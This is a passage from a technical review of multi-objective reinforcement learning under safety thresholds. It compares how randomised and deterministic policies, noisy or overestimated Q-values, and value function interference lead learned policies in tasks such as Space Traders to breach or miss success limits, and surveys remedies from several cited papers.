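Solutions to constrained problems are usually randomised, which raises practical objections. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, point out that randomised behaviour is hard to reproduce and therefore hard to debug. They add that doctors dislike it in treatment plans, and that a manufacturer wants all its products to have the same design.

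These objections are weaker in Space Traders, where the random choice is between two complete plans and is made once, before departure. The trader can also avoid choosing at random by flying II on every fifth mission and TI on the others. That schedule is predictable, anyone can check it afterwards, and it gives the same long-run average as choosing at random.

However, missions still differ under a schedule. Under the 80/20 mix, most crews face a 15% chance of failure and the rest face none, whereas every crew faces 10% under DI. If the crews are people with a claim to equal treatment, the user may prefer DI despite the extra time. A user who would object to the result of one unlucky mission probably has a utility that belongs under ESR.

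Some problems require a deterministic policy, but in other cases the requirement is a habit carried over from single-objective learning, where at least one optimal policy is always deterministic.

### How hard the best deterministic policy is to find

Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, even with two objectives, it is NP-complete to decide whether a deterministic policy without memory can reach a given pair of averages. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

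Their proof uses a task built from a list of whole numbers. The agent is sent at random to one of several states, one for each number, with probability proportional to that number. In each state, it chooses between two goals. To reach the first goal with some exact probability, a deterministic agent must find a group of numbers that adds up to a particular total, which is a well-known hard problem. A randomising agent can achieve any probability by choosing the first goal with that probability in every state.

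Although the problem is hard in the worst case, Delgrange and colleagues approximated the Pareto front in experiments on tasks with tens of thousands of states. They rewrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. They could not have tried every deterministic policy, because there were often more than 10 to the power of 10,000 of them.

McMahan found an approximate polynomial-time method for problems with a single limit on average cost. It gives each state a demand, which is the average amount that the rest of the plan must still deliver. When the agent chooses an action, it also sets a demand for every state that might come next, and the average of those demands must cover the current one.

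In Space Traders, if the demand is a success rate, the agent starts with a demand of 0.88 and, at planet B, sets it to the rate needed after its outward route. It therefore pairs a direct outward route with an indirect return, and an indirect outward route with a direct return. It picks the faster pair, which is direct out and indirect back (DI).

The demand adds the information missing from the augmented state, which records only what the agent has collected. McMahan's full algorithm places demands on the reward rather than the limited cost, so that it can round them to a manageable number of values without exceeding the cost limit. But calculating the demands requires the transition probabilities, which a Q-learning agent doesn't have.

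### Keeping a set of policies

A learner can also delay applying the threshold by collecting many good policies and letting the user choose among their complete returns, as Bryce's planner did with sub-plans. These sets can become very large. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* shows that even with two objectives, the number of corners on the front can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the task. A deterministic front may also contain policies, like DI, that lie between corners.

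*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) presents Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which avoids listing every possibility by repeatedly searching for a policy that beats a chosen reference point on every objective. If the search succeeds, IPRO discards the outcomes that the new policy dominates. If it fails, IPRO discards everything better than the reference point as unattainable. It stops when no undiscovered policy can be further from those already found than a tolerance set by the user. If each objective is divided into 100 steps of that size, IPRO needs at most 199 searches for two objectives, but could need nearly four million for four.

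Each search still has to find one good policy, so it faces the old difficulty. Röpke and colleagues tried a Q-learning method (DQN) and two policy-gradient methods (A2C and PPO). Their DQN agent adds the rewards it has received to its estimate of future rewards, and they acknowledge that this does not quite match the average they want to maximise.

It did worst of the three on Minecart, a task with randomness in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and saves fuel. Its largest gap from the best policies that any tested method found was 1.11, against 0.54 for A2C and 0.66 for PPO. It also did worst on a task without randomness, where its gap was 15.02, against 2.84 for A2C and 5.75 for PPO, so randomness cannot be the only cause.

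Ding and colleagues warn against training one network for many thresholds while still choosing actions state by state. They expect this to fail in random environments for the same reason the single-policy version does.

### Policy-gradient methods

A policy-gradient method doesn't derive its actions from Q-values. It adjusts the numbers that define the policy, in whatever direction improves the result of the policy as a whole. If v is the policy's average return, the direction for a smooth utility f is

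∇f(v) = f′(v) · ∇v

The factor f′(v) measures how much a small increase in each objective is currently worth, and it depends on the average over all episodes. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend trying policy gradients next, although they did not test them on Space Traders.

The agent must estimate v from a limited number of episodes, and errors in v can bias f′(v) when f is nonlinear. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects for this with an estimator that approximates the result of using very large batches of episodes, but needs little extra data. Halving the remaining error takes about four times as much data, which is the best possible rate. The guarantee covers concave utilities, but TLO isn't concave. Its sudden jump at the threshold also provides no useful gradient, so a designer would normally state the threshold as a constraint.

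One objection in the central paper was that most policy-gradient methods produce randomised policies. Röpke and colleagues report that their method typically moved towards deterministic policies during training, and in evaluation they ensured determinism by always taking the most probable action. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because none of their three test tasks combines randomness with a concave region of the front, as Space Traders does. Deep Sea Treasure has a concave front but no randomness, Minecart has randomness but a convex front, and the third task has no randomness and a mostly convex front.

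Taking the most probable action can also fail. In Space Traders, the best randomised policy teleports on the outward journey with probability 0.8. Always taking the more probable action turns it into the deterministic policy TI, which succeeds in only 85% of missions and so falls below the threshold.

In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) present a more principled way to remove the randomness. Their algorithm, C-PG, starts from a deterministic policy and adds noise to its actions or parameters during training so that the agent explores. Each constraint has a penalty that rises when the policy violates it. After training, the user switches the noise off. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the result converges to the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraints. They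 compare C-PG with a method by Rozada and colleagues (2025) that learns a deterministic policy without added noise. That method's guarantee requires data in proportion to 1/ε¹⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 260,000 times as much data.

The proof for C-PG does not contradict the hardness results, because it assumes that the training objective has no poor solutions where the gradient vanishes and learning stops. Montenegro and colleagues also designed the method for continuous control, such as steering a robot, where a little noise changes an action only slightly. In Space Traders, the agent chooses between three separate routes, so its action cannot change slightly, and the guarantee does not automatically apply.

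## Errors in learned values and the breach of safety limits

In their main comparison, Ding and colleagues limited the effect of chance by lowering the learning rate to zero. When they kept the rate constant, the fixes that had worked became unreliable, and some runs ended with policies that broke the 88% limit.

### Small errors near a threshold

With a weighted sum, a small error can cause only a small loss. If the agent overestimates an action's utility by ε and therefore prefers it to the best action, the action's true utility is at most ε lower.

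Near a threshold, the loss can be much larger. Ding and colleagues give an example with two actions, worth (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). Utility equals the second objective if the first exceeds 8.8, and is 100 lower otherwise. (They print the threshold as 0.88, but both actions exceed that, so the example only makes sense with 8.8.) The first action has a utility of 5 and the second −94. If the agent overestimates the second action by 0.5 on the first objective, it estimates its value as (9, 6), with a utility of 6. It therefore chooses the second action and loses 99. With equal weights instead of a threshold, the two actions would be worth 7.5 and 7.25, so the wrong choice would lose 0.25.

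The figure of 99 depends on the arbitrary penalty of 100. The action misses the threshold by only 0.3, which may be trivial for a sales target but fatal for an aircraft's fuel reserve.

### Learning at a constant rate

In Space Traders, small errors in the learned values can change which routes appear to meet the 0.88 threshold for success. At the constant learning rate of 0.01, a Q-value is about as noisy as an average of 200 tries. An acceptable route that succeeds 90% of the time is only 0.02 above the threshold, and its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so the estimate falls below the threshold roughly one time in six. The estimate for teleporting, which succeeds 85% of the time, rises above the threshold roughly one time in eight.

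The agent tends to correct overestimates, because it takes the overrated route more often and learns its true value, but underestimates can last. In one run that Vamplew and colleagues describe in the central paper, the agent twice switched to teleporting home for a while and then returned to the direct route. After about 13,500 episodes, its estimate for the direct route fell below the threshold. By then it was exploring too little to discover the mistake, and it finished with the slow policy II (indirect both ways).

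The final policy is whichever looks best when training stops, so a lucky streak just before then can also affect the choice. The table compares the two learning rates, with 20 runs for each entry.

| Method | Task | Best policy found, falling rate | Best policy found, constant rate | Final policy below 88%, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | Original | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Penalty for failure | Original | 20 | 10 | 4 |
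| Penalty for failure | Delayed failure | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MOSS | Original | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| MOSS | Swapped times | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Choice of a whole policy | Original | 20 | 14 | 3 |
| Choice of a whole policy | Swapped times | 19 | 13 | 4 |
| Choice of a whole policy | Delayed failure | 20 | 10 | 7 |

The unrepaired method ended with ID in 13 runs, II in four, IT in two and the best policy, DI, in one. IT (indirect out, teleport back) succeeds in only 85% of missions. The method reached DI by luck, since accurate Q-values lead it to ID.

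An agent that commits to a whole policy makes no local decisions, so noise alone explains its drop to 14, 13 and 10 correct runs. In one run, the policy DD, which succeeds 81% of the time, twice looked best for a while after several unlikely successes in a row.

With a falling rate, none of the 160 runs behind the table ended below 88%, compared with 34 with a constant rate. In these tasks, then, noise caused the breaches of the safety limit, while local decision-making wasted time.

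Lowering the learning rate works well when the environment stays the same, but an agent that has to keep adapting cannot stop learning. A designer could instead set a stricter threshold than the real one, but in Space Traders any threshold above 0.9 rules out DI and leaves only the much slower II. Testing the final policy before use would also help designers reject a bad policy, though not find a better one. Over 1,200 test missions, IT's measured success rate would have a standard error of about 0.01, so its true rate of 85% would be about three standard errors below the limit.

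### Overestimation

Q-learning is also known to overestimate values. It uses the highest of several noisy estimates as the value of the next state, and the highest estimate is often too high by chance. In single-objective reinforcement learning this may do no harm, because overestimating every value by the same amount doesn't change their order. In the paper they revised in April 2026, Vamplew and colleagues tested whether this also holds with several objectives.

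They used a variant of the submarine task with ten Pareto-optimal policies, only four of which a weighted sum can select. To isolate the effect of overestimation, they left out learning altogether. The agent received the true return of each policy plus an artificial error and picked the policy that looked best. It made 1,000 choices with each of three utility functions, and the weights or threshold changed at random each time:

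- a weighted sum
- TLO, with a threshold on time between −20 and 0
- Chebyshev distance, which judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, here (20.1, −0.9)

In one version, the experimenters added the same error δ to both objectives of every policy, with δ ranging from 0 to 5. The weighted sum never led to a wrong choice. With TLO, even the smallest errors caused many wrong choices, and the largest made almost every choice wrong. Chebyshev distance fell between the two. TLO's mistakes also lost more utility, relative to the worst possible choice, than those under Chebyshev distance.

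For example, with a time threshold of −13, a policy with a return of (18.5, −14) narrowly fails to meet the threshold and ranks eighth. An error of 2.5 makes its time appear to be −11.5, which moves it up to first place.

Adding δ to every time value has the same effect as loosening the threshold by δ. So if some policy can meet the limit, every mistake in this version of the experiment breaks the limit. A designer who knew δ could tighten the threshold by δ to compensate, but the size of the error is usually unknown.

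In another version, the error varied by policy and objective, each drawn at random between 0 and δ. Even after accounting for the smaller average error, this did more damage under all three utility functions. The weighted sum now led to mistakes too, though it remained far more robust than TLO. Chebyshev distance led to more wrong choices than the weighted sum, but at large errors it lost slightly less utility.

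The central paper asked whether a smoother function, such as Chebyshev distance, would withstand noise better than TLO, and these results suggest that it does. However, a smooth function has no hard limit, so a large enough gain elsewhere may outweigh a small breach.

### Value function interference

More training can reduce noise, but an agent can choose badly even when every Q-value is an exact average. Vamplew and colleagues call this problem value function interference. It arises when the agent averages different return vectors and then applies the utility function to the average, whereas ESR requires applying the utility function to each return vector before averaging.

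Their example has three objectives and the utility function U = 2v₁ − v₂v₃, where v₂ and v₃ are always negative. The agent chooses once between two actions.

| Action | Return | Average utility (ESR) | Utility of the average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), equally likely | 9 | 5 |
| Certain | (8, −3, −3) | 7 | 7 |

The random action has a utility of 9 whichever return it produces, but its Q-value settles at the average return, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5. The agent therefore takes the certain action, which would be correct under SER, and loses 2 units of utility in every episode.

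The group tested many combinations of learning rate and exploration, running 100 trials of 500 episodes for each. At learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Only very high rates worked, probably because the Q-value then stays close to the latest return rather than the average. Vamplew and colleagues doubt that such rates would work in more complex random tasks.

Averaging undervalues the random action in this example, but with a concave utility it overvalues risky actions, which is usually worse for safety.

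Interference can also occur without randomness in the environment. In a second task, the agent first chooses between states B and C. State B offers a choice between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), which are now both certain and worth 9 each. The best action in C gives (8, −3, −3), worth 7. The agent should go to B, where both actions are equally good.

Q-learning usually breaks ties at random. An agent that does so in B receives each vector about half the time, so the Q-value for going to B drifts towards (7, −3, −3). This looks worse than C, so the agent goes to C. The problem can't arise with a single objective, because tied actions have the same value, or with a weighted sum, because any average of two tied vectors has the same utility as both.

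One fix is to break ties the same way every time. Always favouring the lower-numbered action led to 1,493 fewer wrong results than random tie-breaking, a reduction equal to almost 30% of all trials. Going to B was the lower-numbered action, so this rule might have helped just by favouring the right answer. The group also tried favouring the higher-numbered action, which still led to 1,385 fewer wrong results, so most of the improvement must have come from removing the randomness.

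Some settings still failed in every trial. Vamplew and colleagues suspect that the agent's preferred action in B kept changing while it learned, which mixes the two vectors much as random tie-breaking does. To test this, they lowered the first reward of one of the tied actions by 0.0001. Almost all trials then succeeded, even with random tie-breaking.

This supports their explanation, but it also suggests that the failure in this small task depends on an almost exact tie. Larger systems may fail without one. The group cites research showing that the preferred action changes extremely often in deep Q-learning, where a neural network estimates the Q-values.

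### When the augmented state is enough

The central paper holds that the standard augmented state is adequate for ESR when rewards are random but transitions are deterministic. The choice between an action with a random reward and one with a certain reward is a counterexample, because its transitions are deterministic.

The difference depends on whether the random event comes before or after the choice. In the central paper's own task, the agent receives a random reward of 1 or 3 before the only choice that matters. It knows which reward it received when it chooses, and each available action has only one possible result. Its Q-values at that point don't average over different outcomes, so it finds the ESR policy. If the random event comes after the choice, the agent can use only an average of the possible outcomes. In longer tasks, the same problem can affect any choice with random consequences.

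If a limit in Space Traders requires every mission to reach a success score of 0.88, only policy II is acceptable. At planet B, however, the standard agent accepts the direct return because its average score is 0.9, although no single mission scores 0.9. The agent therefore follows ID, under which one mission in ten fails.

The augmented state is not at fault here. The trouble lies in the Q-values, which hold average returns where the agent needs average utilities.

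### Remedies under ESR

Vamplew and colleagues suggest distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns how likely each return is, as one remedy. For the random action, the agent would store (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), each with probability 0.5. It could then apply U to each and get the correct average of 9. They did not test this. Learning a whole distribution takes more data than learning an average, especially when the outcomes that matter for safety are rare.

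Ding and colleagues hope that distributional methods might also help under SER. These methods would not fix Space Traders on their own, because the distribution learned at planet B leaves out the missions that never reached it. For the direct return, that distribution is a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure.

Another approach, which the group credits to Cai and colleagues, rewards the agent at each step according to the utility of its running total. If each reward is the change in that utility, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode, and an ordinary single-objective algorithm can maximise ESR directly. This removes interference and may reduce the effect of overestimation. But the agent no longer learns a separate value for each objective, so its choices are harder to explain, and it cannot learn policies for several utility functions at once. The method is also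 close to the single-number approach that the group had argued against.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, offer an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee. For each combination of state s, accumulated reward R and number of remaining steps t, it calculates the best achievable average utility V. When no steps remain, V is simply the utility of R. Otherwise, without discounting,

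V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for action a. The algorithm averages utilities, as ESR requires. To keep the number of combinations manageable, it rounds accumulated rewards down to a grid.

The guarantee applies only to smooth utility functions, because near a hard threshold a tiny rounding error can change the utility greatly. When the threshold is a required minimum, rounding down should at least make the agent too cautious rather than too bold. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The method also assumes that each action in each state has a fixed reward, although transitions may be random. A designer can represent random rewards by making each possible reward a separate next state, but this makes the task larger.

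The calculation requires the transition probabilities, and Peng and colleagues describe a second algorithm that learns them through exploration. They tested only the calculation, in two environments without randomness. In one, an agent collects resources while avoiding enemies, and damage above 2 brings a steeply rising penalty, much like a softened safety limit. Their method scored 3.4 on average, compared with 1.4 for the best alternative. In the other, a taxi task with two groups of passengers, their method was worse than a simple mixture of policies at helping the worse-served group, scoring 3.0 compared with 4.1. Both tests used a much coarser grid than the guarantee requires.

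All these remedies depend on knowing the rewards received so far, which may be impossible after deployment. In Vamplew and Foale's random-payment example, an agent that observes its rewards scores 4, while one that doesn't averages 2. They then add a safe alternative that always scores 3. This is the best choice for an agent that cannot observe its rewards, but an agent trained with full information has learned to avoid it. They therefore recommend training the agent with the same reward model it will use after deployment.

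### Limits on averages and limits on episodes

A limit under SER applies to the average, so single episodes may break it. This suits a delivery company's fuel use or a required success rate over many missions. It works poorly when the harm falls on a particular person. If the average radiation dose must not exceed 10 units, a hospital can give nine patients 5 units each and one patient 55 and still comply. Limits on each patient's dose, or on the force a robot may apply to someone, belong under ESR.

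Even ESR does not guarantee that every episode stays within the limit. It averages utilities, so a policy that occasionally breaks the limit can still be chosen if it gains enough in other episodes. With a penalty of 100, a 1% chance of a breach lowers the average utility by only 1. An absolute ban would require an unlimited penalty, which would rule out any policy with any chance of a breach, and in many real environments that means every policy.

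Many practical rules combine the two kinds of limit. For example, a robot might be allowed to exceed the force limit in at most one task in a thousand. The designer can score each task 1 if the robot stays within the limit and 0 if it doesn't, and require an average of at least 0.999. This is a threshold under SER, like the 88% success rate in Space Traders, so choosing actions state by state can fail in the same way. Noise is also a greater problem with rare events, because a robot that breaks the limit twice as often as allowed still has about a two-in-three chance of completing 200 tasks without a breach.

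The group first reported the problem with noise in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021). The agents in this study had a main task and a second objective that discouraged unnecessary changes to their surroundings. The group compared several rules based on lexicographic ordering and found that noisy Q-values interfered with nonlinear action selection. Agents with a safety threshold could balance the task and its side effects well, but during learning they sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of crossing the threshold was too high.

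Like Space Traders, the tasks used to study interference and overestimation are too small to show how often these failures would occur in a real car or robot. The main interference example has a single choice, and the overestimation experiment involved no learning. Ding and colleagues expect the problems to be worse with neural networks, which add approximation errors, but they did not test this. They also note that the field's standard test tasks contain little randomness, which may explain why these failures went unreported for so long.
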